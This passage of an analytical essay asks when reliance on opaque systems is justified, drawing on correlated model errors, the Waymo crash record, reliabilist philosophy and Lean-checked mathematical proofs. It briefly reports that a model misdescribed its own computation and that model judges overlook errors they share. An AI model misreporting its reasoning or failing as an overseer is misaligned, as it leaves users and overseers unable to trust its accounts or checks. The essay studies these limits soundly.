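Models from the same company agreed more often. Accurate models also shared more errors with each other, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. If that continues, models will become less useful for checking one another as they improve.

Random guessing is a weak baseline, though. A good examiner includes a tempting wrong answer, and people who misunderstand the question tend to choose it too. The answer key may also be wrong for some questions, as it was for many of the airline tasks in τ-bench. Two models that both give the true answer would then count as sharing a mistake, and this would happen more often with accurate models. Kim and colleagues' measure also doesn't show how often two models get the same question wrong, which matters more to someone who wants one model to catch the other's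 errors.

Their test of models as judges is more relevant to that use. A model marking a weaker model's answers scored them too high because it accepted mistakes it would have made itself. The effect was often larger when both models came from the same company.

A hospital might want a second model to check the doses the first one recommends. Suppose the first gives a wrong dose in 12 answers per 1,000, and the second catches 90 per cent of wrong doses in a test where the errors are unrelated to its own. The hospital might then expect about one wrong dose per 1,000 answers to get through. But if the two models make so many of the same mistakes that the second catches only half of the first one's real errors, six will get through. The hospital can measure how many do by having pharmacists check answers that the second model approved. A separate program that compares each dose with a table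 of maximum doses would probably be a more independent check, since it doesn't learn from the same text.

### How far a driverless car has to drive

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they were as safe as human drivers. The death rate on American roads was then 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, a fleet would have to drive 3/1.09 × 100 million miles, or about 275 million, without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

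That distance is enough only if nobody dies. To estimate a fatality rate like the human one to within 20 per cent, a fleet has to drive far enough for about 96 deaths, because the relative error shrinks with the square root of the number of events:

1.96 / √96 ≈ 0.2

At the human fatality rate, this takes about 8.8 billion miles. Even so, the safety of driving is much easier to measure than that of flight. At 30 miles an hour, the human rate is roughly one death in 3 million hours, which is more than 300 times the rate of catastrophic failures allowed in aviation. Less severe crashes are even more frequent.

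### The Waymo record

Waymo's cars use neural networks to interpret their surroundings, and they have driven about the distance given in Kalra and Paddock's first figure. Waymo says that by the end of June 2026 its cars had covered 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares their crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, whoever was at fault.

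By this comparison, Waymo's cars had 95 per cent fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death, 82 per cent fewer that set off an airbag in any vehicle, and 82 per cent fewer that caused any reported injury. The published percentages and differences imply that Waymo's cars had 3 serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 58, and 183 crashes with any injury where human drivers would have had about 1,024. The table shows the most common types of injury crash.

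| Type of injury crash | Human drivers (expected) | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

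The improvement is smallest for rear-end crashes, perhaps because a careful driver can do little about a car coming from behind.

Chance alone can't explain a difference this large, even though three is a small number. If the human figure of 58 is right, the 95 per cent interval for the reduction in serious crashes runs from about 85 to 99 per cent. For all injury crashes, it runs from about 79 to 85 per cent. Waymo reported a 92 per cent reduction in serious crashes after 170 million miles and a 94 per cent reduction after 220 million (Waymo, 2026). The estimate has been stable, although the second total includes the miles in the first.

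Those intervals account only for chance variation in the number of Waymo's crashes. A bigger worry is whether the human figures are comparable. Waymo raises the human injury rate because an estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the expected number of injury crashes would fall from 1,024 to about 700, and the reduction from 82 to about 74 per cent. The figures for airbags and serious injuries include no such adjustment, so they probably make human drivers look slightly safer than they are.

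Waymo also weights the human rates to match where in each city its cars drive most. It can't adjust for time of day, because the data on human mileage are annual averages. The comparison group includes drunk drivers, distracted drivers and people in old cars, so the results don't show that Waymo is safer than an alert driver in a new car. The reinsurer Swiss Re led a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles that partly addresses this problem by comparing Waymo with human drivers of recent models. Waymo had 90 per cent fewer injury claims.

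Waymo did the main analysis itself and has an interest in the result. But US law requires operators to report every crash with an injury or an airbag deployment, and Waymo publishes the case numbers and mileage so that others can repeat the calculation. Its researchers have also published the method in peer-reviewed journals. This evidence is far better than a company's assurance, and it makes a strong case that Waymo's service has caused fewer injuries than average human driving would have in the same places.

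### What the record can't settle

Deaths are still too rare to show whether Waymo's cars are involved in fewer of them than human drivers are. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have had about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. Even if Waymo's cars had been involved in none, a fleet no safer than people would have had about a 5 per cent chance of the same result. For this reason, Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately. Its researchers have instead reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Waymo's software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. Those results are encouraging, but they depend on Waymo's own simulator.

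The record also covers a limited range of driving. The comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven too little for a separate estimate, and none of the five areas gets much snow. Analysts cited in Quartz (2026) note that the cars use only urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. People at a remote centre can also advise a car in a confusing situation, so the record reflects how the cars perform with this help.

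Waymo's figures combine every version of its software since the service began. A new release could be worse than the average of the old ones, so strictly it needs its own record, as new weights would in the hospital's case. Waymo approves each release using tests and a written safety case, which is a structured argument that the system is safe enough. The road record shows whether this approval process has worked so far, and it supports trust in the next release only if Waymo keeps applying the process equally well.

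Waymo's recalls, which are mostly software updates, show what kinds of faults can go undetected. The first came in February 2024, after two of its cars hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other while a tow truck was pulling it at an odd angle. Both cars made the same mistake because they ran the same software. Waymo issued further recalls in May 2025, after cars had hit gates and chains, and in December 2025, because cars had driven past stopped school buses. The school-bus fault is the most worrying for anyone relying on crash statistics. A car that illegally passes a bus usually hits nobody, so crash counts would not reveal the fault until a car hit a child.

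### Which of these conditions language models meet

Counting Waymo's crashes did not require an explanation of its neural networks, but the count is informative partly because one mile of city driving is similar enough to another that the crash rate over a million miles helps predict the rate over the next million. Messages to a chatbot vary far more. A billion of them might include requests for limericks, tax advice and insulin doses, so the overall error rate would be of little use to someone who asked only about insulin. An error rate for the hospital's medication questions would be more useful, though the hospital would still have to count questions from the children's ward separately.

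Crashes are also hard to miss because they damage things, the cars' sensors record them, and the law requires a report. A language model's false statements are much easier to miss. Programming is a partial exception, since a program that crashes or fails a test reveals the mistake, but faults that the tests miss can stay hidden for years. A hospital would have to pay pharmacists to look for false statements in a random sample of answers for as long as it used the model.

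Waymo could compare its cars with people because governments had been recording human crashes and mileage for decades. Few of the jobs people give to language models have a baseline like that. Hospitals rarely know how often their own staff recommend a wrong dose, so a measured rate of 1.2 per cent for a model could be better than the staff's rate or much worse. Researchers can build a baseline for a particular job, as they did in the Kenyan clinics, but the result applies only to that job.

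General-purpose models differ most from driverless cars in their operating limits, and this is also the difference their users can do most about. Waymo doesn't accept trips outside its service area, so it can expand into new conditions gradually and measure how its cars perform in each. ChatGPT accepts almost any question. A hospital can set its own limits by having staff choose the drug, age and weight from a form instead of typing freely, and by having the form refer any patient outside the tested range to a pharmacist. Instructing the model to answer only questions about adults is a weaker limit, because it works only if the model follows the instruction.

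## Whether justified reliance requires understanding

People have relied on bridges, medicines and aircraft that they could not fully explain, and philosophers disagree about when this is justified. The table compares these cases on five features that affect how much past success supports future trust. It includes a human doctor because several of the arguments compare AI with people.

| | Is it fixed? | Are its conditions bounded? | Does success in one test extend to others? | Are failures visible? | Is there an independent record? |
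|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iron bridge | Mostly, but iron weakens | Loads yes, wind poorly | Yes, to lighter loads | Yes | Yes, from inspectors and inquests |
| Medicine | Yes | Yes, by approved uses | To similar patients | Unusual harms only | Yes, from trials and regulators |
| Flight software | Between releases | Yes, by specification | Partly | Usually | Yes, from accident investigators |
| Waymo's cars | Between releases | Yes, by service area | To similar roads | Crashes yes, other faults less so | Partly, from compulsory crash reports |
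| Model for a hospital's dose questions | If the supplier keeps the version | If staff use a form | To similar questions | If pharmacists check | If the hospital keeps one |
| Chatbot for any question | Often not | No | Weakly | Often not | Very little |
| Human doctor | Changes slowly | Yes, by training and licence | Fairly well | Partly | Yes, from examiners and employers |

Only the chatbot does badly in every column. A weakness in one column needn't rule out justified reliance if people compensate for it elsewhere, as randomised trials do for drug harms that doctors can't easily see. The hospital can improve most of the entries in its own row without learning anything about the model's weights.

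### Reliability as a justification

The philosopher Paul Humphreys, writing about computer simulations, called a process opaque to a person who doesn't know all the steps that bear on whether to believe its result. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, distinguish having no access to the steps from having access but being unable to check them all. Someone who checked one operation a second would need about 32 million years to check a simulation that performs 10^15 operations, so if justified belief required that check, nobody could justifiably believe the result.

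Durán and Formanek avoid this conclusion with a theory they call computational reliabilism. It has two main premises: a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs, and a computation can be such a process even if nobody can follow it. The first premise comes from Alvin Goldman, who compared a reliable process to a good espresso machine. If today's good cup came from a reliable machine, tomorrow's will probably be good too, whereas a good cup from a bad machine was luck. (This assumes that tomorrow's machine is the same one and that it is still making espresso.)

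On Goldman's theory, a person's belief can be justified even if they don't know that the process that produced it is reliable. Durán and Formanek also expect researchers to give reasons for trusting the methods they use to establish reliability. Those methods then need support of their own, and Durán and Formanek admit that they can't say where this chain of support ends. The problem isn't specific to opaque systems, because someone who traces a model's internal computation also depends on tools and reasoning that need support.

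They list four sources of evidence for reliability, and language models do unevenly on them:

- **Verification and validation.** Verification checks that a program correctly carries out a mathematical model, and validation compares its results with the world. The hospital's pharmacists can validate answers about doses. Verification has much less to work with, because nobody has written down the function that a language model should compute.
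- **Robustness analysis.** Researchers build several different models and see whether they agree. In one example, two quite different simulations of an epidemic in Italy agreed closely about when it would peak, though one predicted a somewhat larger epidemic. Agreement among language models counts for less, because they share many mistakes.
- **A history of successes and failures.** Developers learn which methods work, and a new model benefits from this. But the GPT-4o update of April 2025 came from a company with plenty of experience, and it still behaved differently from its predecessor.
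- **Expert knowledge.** Experts choose the assumptions and can recognise an implausible result. Durán and Formanek consider this source rather weak by itself.

Computational reliabilism allows people to trust a language model, but for a general-purpose chatbot they have little of the evidence it requires. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* argues that people already implicitly adopt reliabilism about machine learning. If so, many of them have concluded that a model is trustworthy without collecting that evidence.

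### When a high score isn't enough

*Beyond transparency* (Durán 2025) extends the theory to machine learning and warns against equating reliability with accuracy. Its example is a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. They used about 1,850 identity photographs, about 1,120 of them of people with no convictions. The network scored 0.954 on a standard measure. When they assigned the labels at random and retrained it, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, so it had evidently found some real difference between the two sets of photographs.

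The score means that, given one photograph from each group, the network ranked the criminal higher about 95 per cent of the time. Durán takes it to mean that the network classified about 95 per cent of the faces correctly. Suppose the network also classified 90 per cent of each group correctly, and the police used it on 10,000 people, including 100 criminals. It would flag 90 criminals and 990 innocent people, so only about one in twelve of those flagged would be a criminal. The network would be as accurate as in the test, but criminals made up about 40 per cent of the test photographs and only 1 per cent of the people checked.

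Durán objects to predicting criminality from faces because criminality depends on laws and social conditions, and no accepted science connects it to the shape of a face. On this view, an algorithm's reliability depends on its technical performance, its fit with scientific knowledge, and whether scientific and other communities accept it after scrutiny. This makes reliabilism more plausible, but it means that justified reliance still requires understanding the subject, though not the network.

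The demand for a theory before relying on a result seems too strong as a general rule. It would have ruled out aspirin, which is London's example. A missing theory is a reason to test more widely, because nobody knows which changes in conditions would make the result disappear. Wu and Zhang's photographs covered very few such changes.

Durán also notes that a system can be reliable in one place and not another. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, was reportedly successful in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched or nearly matched those of local doctors. Disagreement with local doctors doesn't prove the system was wrong, and Durán adds that IBM's original claims may have been exaggerated. Still, a Danish hospital couldn't rely on the American results alone.

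### Who is relying on it, and for what

The same output can be reliable evidence for one person and misleading for another. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* (Schmidt and Blatt, 2026) gives the example of a rescue robot whose screen shows "door, 100%". A developer who knows the system's limits may look again, while an inexperienced police officer may conclude that the object is certainly a door. Schmidt and Blatt argue that reliability is a property of the whole process by which a person forms a belief, including how they interpret the output. The British study of medical chatbots supports this view, because the models did much better on their own than when members of the public used them.

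Schmidt and Blatt also argue that the reliability people should demand depends on what is at stake. A simple calculation shows why. If acting on a correct answer brings a benefit b and acting on a wrong one does harm h, acting is worthwhile on average when the probability p that the answer is correct satisfies

p > h / (h + b)

A mistake in a draft letter might do as much harm as a good draft does good, in which case p, the probability that the model's output is correct, has to exceed one half to justify relying on it. If a mistake in a dose does 999 times as much harm as a correct answer does good, p has to exceed 99.9 per cent. The threshold for reliability therefore depends on the job, and a model can be reliable enough for one job in a hospital and not for another.

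Most users can't assess any of this themselves. Schmidt and Blatt conclude that users have to depend on certification, which needs independent institutions and agreed standards. Schmidt and Blatt accept reliabilism in some circumstances, but doubt that it can replace explanation in every sensitive use.

### What people want an explanation for

The philosopher Maya Krishnan argued in 2020 that people who demand interpretability usually want to justify a decision or make sure that it doesn't discriminate, and that an explanation is only one way to do this. A bank can check whether its model treats two groups fairly by comparing how often the model refuses equally creditworthy applicants from each. Krishnan also argued that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so treating it as the goal can make people overlook better solutions.

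This argument works well where the real aim is measurable. The hospital wants correct doses, and its pharmacists can count the wrong ones. The argument works less well when an expert and a model disagree about a single patient. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, calls this the reconciliation problem, a term he credits to Krishnan. Reliabilists can reply that the doctor should defer to whichever is more reliable.

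Suppose that exactly one of two treatments is right, that a model picks it 95 per cent of the time and a doctor 90 per cent, and that their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the chance that the model is right is

(0.95 × 0.10) / (0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90) ≈ 0.68

The doctor will be right more often by deferring to the model, but the model will still be wrong in about a third of the disagreements. The doctor would do better by finding out what the model had overlooked, such as an allergy, and may not need an account of the model's internals to do so. The model could cite a passage in a treatment guideline, and the doctor could check whether it supports the recommendation, even if the passage played no part in producing that recommendation. This version of Krishnan's point still holds, because the doctor needs a reason for the treatment more than a description of the computation.

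Hatherley thinks updates make the problem worse. A doctor may enter the same findings for two patients, one before an update and one after, and get different diagnoses, and the newer one isn't necessarily better. He uses the term "update opacity" for users' inability to tell how or why an update has changed a system. He cites a 2019 study by Bansal and colleagues in which updates disrupted people's sense of when to trust a system, and people and machine performed worse together until the people had relearned when to trust it.

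He also doubts that the more reliable party is always easy to identify. In a hypothetical example, a model is right for 95 per cent of all patients and doctors for 93 per cent, but for newborns the model is right for 70 per cent and doctors for 90 per cent. For a newborn, the newborn figures are obviously the ones to use. The choice is harder for a patient who belongs to several groups with different results, and some groups will be too small to measure accuracy reliably.

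### Evidence about the subject

Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, asks whether scientists can learn about the world from a network they don't understand. She argues that the main obstacle is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to what it is supposed to represent, rather than the model's opacity.

Her simplest example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Two kinds of coin on a board stand for two groups of people, and a coin moves to an empty square if fewer than 30 per cent of its neighbours are its own kind. The board ends up segregated, even though a coin can stay put when most of its neighbours are the other kind. This shows how mild preferences could segregate a city. Researchers needed evidence about real people's preferences to show that this actually happens, and knowing more about the board or the computer program wouldn't have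 helped.

Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque. One identifies skin cancer from photographs, and doctors already know a lot about how the appearance of a mole relates to cancer. Another predicts diseases from medical records, but the link between the records and the diseases is less certain. It did badly on uncomplicated diabetes, perhaps because doctors test for that routinely, which suggests that it partly relied on doctors' decisions to order tests. The third guesses sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites. Given photographs of one gay and one straight person, it correctly identified which was which 91 per cent of the time for men and 83 per cent for women. Its developers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence sexual orientation, but the network had also used grooming and poses.

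The comparison shows that evidence about the subject makes a large difference, but all three networks are equally opaque, so it can't show how much a less opaque one would add. Sullivan also compares the hidden details of a network with the different ways a program can compute 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. A user doesn't need to know which way the program uses, because the answer should be 5,040 with any of them. But the user knows what function the program is meant to compute and can check it. Nobody has a comparably short description of the function a large network computes, so its hidden details may matter.

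Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, objects that Sullivan expects too much from such models. In her view, the models find real statistical connections in the data, but scientists don't know the causes behind them. This matters for reliance because a real connection can disappear when its cause does. For example, the pneumonia network's link between asthma and survival was real but depended on intensive care.

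Sullivan's argument is about scientific understanding, so it needs some adapting to apply to reliance. A skin-cancer network has one subject, and researchers can establish the link between the model and the disease once for a given group of patients. Sullivan notes that this network was trained mainly on images of white skin and is unreliable on other skin. Users ask a chatbot about many subjects, and evidence that its answers about skin cancer are reliable doesn't show that its answers about tax law are.

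### When conditions change

The best argument for requiring some explanation is that a track record is evidence only about conditions like those it covers. To rely on a model in new conditions, someone has to judge that they are similar in the ways that matter, and the record may not show which ways those are.

Suppose a model has given 1,000 correct doses, all to patients with healthy kidneys. It might be adjusting the dose for kidney function, or it might be repeating the usual adult dose, and either would explain the record. If the hospital admits a patient on dialysis, a model that repeats the usual dose could kill the patient, while one that adjusts for kidney function may be safe. Someone who knew how the model reached its answers would know which kind it was.

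A reliabilist can answer that the hospital should test the model on some questions about dialysis. That is good advice for changes someone has anticipated, but Hatherley gives examples of changes that staff could easily miss. A hospital might replace its record-keeping software, so that the same information reaches the model in a different format. Wealthier residents might move into the area and bring a different mix of diseases. A celebrity might announce a rare illness, after which many more people ask to be examined for it. In each case, the old error rate may no longer hold even though the model hasn't changed.

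An explanation could help by showing what the model's success depends on, but only if it is correct and covers the relevant part of the computation. Cardiologists before the CAST trial had an explanation that was wrong, and patients died as a result. The tools for tracing a language model's computation still leave most of it unexplained. Explanations from these tools are useful for suggesting where a model might fail, but people still have to test those suggestions.

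Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, takes a middle position that fits this evidence fairly well. He argues that opacity in medical AI is a problem to the extent that it threatens either the system's performance on new patients or the decisions doctors make with it. Alvarado (2024), in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, objects more strongly to reliabilism. One of his three challenges is that we can't judge an artefact's reliability without considering features internal to it.

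Reliabilists have to address the limits of reliability, because their definition includes them. Following William Alston, Durán writes that a reliable instrument usually gives good results "over an appropriate range of cases". Bridge engineers could work out part of that range from beam theory, and Waymo draws a boundary on a map. Neither method required a full account of how the thing worked, but each gave people a reason to rely on its track record in some cases and not in others. People who ask a chatbot whatever they like have no such theory or boundary.

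### Trusting people

Nobody can trace the computation in a doctor's brain either. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) say that critics hold AI to an unrealistically high standard, perhaps because they overestimate how transparent people are. People often give reasons for a decision that don't match the process that produced it. Claude 3.5 Haiku did something similar when it described carrying a one, a step it hadn't performed. They argue that even opaque AI is, or easily could be, at least as transparent as a human decision-maker, and that if this much transparency is enough for people, it should be enough for AI.

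Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, describes psychological research by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who think people object to opaque algorithms partly because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide. That would explain why many people hold algorithms to a stricter standard than human decision-makers. It doesn't settle whether this double standard is wrong, since people can hold a sensible view for a bad reason.

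In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill accepts that people are opaque but denies that this makes opaque AI acceptable. He argues that human opacity varies little between people and changes very slowly, and that people have had a long time to learn its effects. AI systems differ widely in their data and goals, and they change quickly. A biased employer will probably be biased in familiar ways, but a model might discriminate in a way nobody has thought to look for.

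This is a strong reply to the claim that equal transparency is enough, but a weaker argument for transparency itself. Hill concedes that there might be no relevant difference if there were a single kind of opaque AI that changed slowly and that people had observed for a long time. A hospital could come closer to those conditions by keeping one version of a model for years and recording its mistakes, even if it understood the model no better.

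One reason it is reasonable to trust people whose brains nobody can explain is that people share a design, so their abilities tend to go together. An examiner can ask a trainee pharmacist 200 questions and draw conclusions about how the trainee would answer thousands more. Someone who can calculate a difficult dose for a newborn, for example, almost certainly knows the usual adult dose of a common painkiller. Examiners are relying on a rough theory of people, learned from experience, and they have no equivalent theory for language models.

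Accountability is another possible basis for reliance. A doctor who harms patients through carelessness can lose a licence, and so has a reason to stop and ask when unsure. With a language model, the penalty has to fall on the supplier or on the hospital that uses it. This can still encourage care, as it does at airlines and drug companies, which are careful partly because carelessness is expensive. But it works only if somebody can trace the harm to the model, which is difficult when its wrong answers look like its right ones.

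People also learn through long acquaintance when to rely on each other. A surgeon who has worked with the same anaesthetist for ten years may know when to question her judgement. ChatGPT users had less time to get to know GPT-4o, which OpenAI kept there for less than two years and changed several times. A hospital's staff also differ, so if one doctor has a dangerous misconception about a drug, a colleague may notice. But if a thousand hospitals use the same model, they are all exposed at once to any such misconception it has.

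Trusting people is still risky. The British doctor Harold Shipman murdered about 215 patients, according to the official inquiry, before his arrest in 1998. He held a licence, and many of his patients had known and liked him for years. Most of his victims were elderly, so their deaths didn't look suspicious. An independent comparison of death rates between doctors might well have exposed him earlier, which suggests that noticeable failures and independent records matter at least as much as knowing the person.

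There is also a practical reason to hold a model to a stricter standard than a person. Inspecting a person's brain to find out why they made a decision would be a serious intrusion, even if it were possible. People don't generally object to inspecting a model on those grounds, so the stricter standard is easier to justify where inspection would reveal something useful.

### Checking the answer instead of its source

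People can sometimes check a claim instead of deciding whether to trust its source. If someone claims that 8,051 is 83 × 97, it doesn't matter whether they calculated it or guessed, because anyone can multiply the two numbers. Proof checkers extend this kind of checking to mathematical proofs.

Lean is a programming language in which people write mathematical statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. Take the claim that the sum of two even numbers is even. In Lean, "n is even" means that there is some number k for which n = k + k. The author of the proof may assume that the first number is r + r and the second is s + s, and has to produce a k for their sum. If the author offers r + s, it remains to show that

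(r + r) + (s + s) = (r + s) + (r + s)

which follows from the rules for rearranging sums. A fairly small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows, by fixed rules, from definitions, axioms and theorems it has already checked. If the author offers r × s instead, the equation doesn't hold in general and no valid proof of it will exist, so the kernel will reject whatever the author submits. The kernel applies the same rules whether a professor or a language model wrote the proof.

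People still have to trust the kernel, but it is much smaller than a language model, and programmers can read it. Programmers have also written separate checkers for the same proofs, so a mistake in one checker is less likely to go unnoticed.

In August 2026 OpenAI published solutions to ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, produced by an internal version of its Astra model. Quartz (2026) reports that each problem had been open for at least ten years, and that the release included a 249-page manuscript and Lean proofs of all ten results. Zvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes a statement that the model found the arguments, people used it to turn them into manuscripts, and it then wrote the Lean versions. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* adds that OpenAI staff helped with the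 Lean proofs and that the company takes responsibility for their correctness.

Willison (2026) points out that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems the model had tried and failed to solve. This is a serious omission for anyone trying to predict whether the model will solve the next problem, because ten successes in ten attempts would be very different from ten in a thousand. But it doesn't affect whether the ten theorems are true, since a proof's validity doesn't depend on how many failed attempts came before it.

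Lean lets an author write "sorry" in place of a missing step, but gives a warning. Quartz reports that OpenAI's files contain no such gaps and concludes that Lean has fully verified every step. That is nearly right, but an author can also add a disputed claim as an axiom without leaving such a gap. A careful reader therefore uses Lean to list the axioms each proof depends on.

A harder problem is whether the formal statement matches what the mathematicians meant. Lean's counting numbers don't go below zero, so by convention 3 − 5 is 0, and 3 − 5 + 5 is 5. Someone who forgets this can correctly prove a theorem other than the one they intended. A statement can also be true only because nothing meets its conditions. Lean will accept a proof that every even prime number greater than 2 is a perfect square, because there are no such primes. Arkolith's *OpenAI Astra Puts AI Math Claims on a Proof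 Clock* notes that experts still have to check OpenAI's translation into code and judge how much each result matters. This takes work, but reading a statement and its definitions usually takes much less time than checking the whole proof.

Even a mathematical proof needs expert readers if it has no formal version, because a persuasive argument with one false step looks much like a sound one. OpenAI had tried ten other research problems in February, and its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) states that correctness on those problems is "hard to establish without expert review".

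Most of the work people give to language models has no equivalent of a proof checker like Lean, because nobody can state precisely what a correct answer would be. A program can check that a dose is below the maximum and in the right units, but not that it is right for a patient whose records leave out the herbal medicine she takes. Software has the same difficulty when the specification is bad, as it was for the 737 MAX. For a diagnosis or a summary of a patient's history, people have to judge the answer themselves. If checking a dose takes a pharmacist as long as working it out, the hospital gains little from the model. If the pharmacist checks only some of the answers, the hospital is relying on the model's error rate for the rest.
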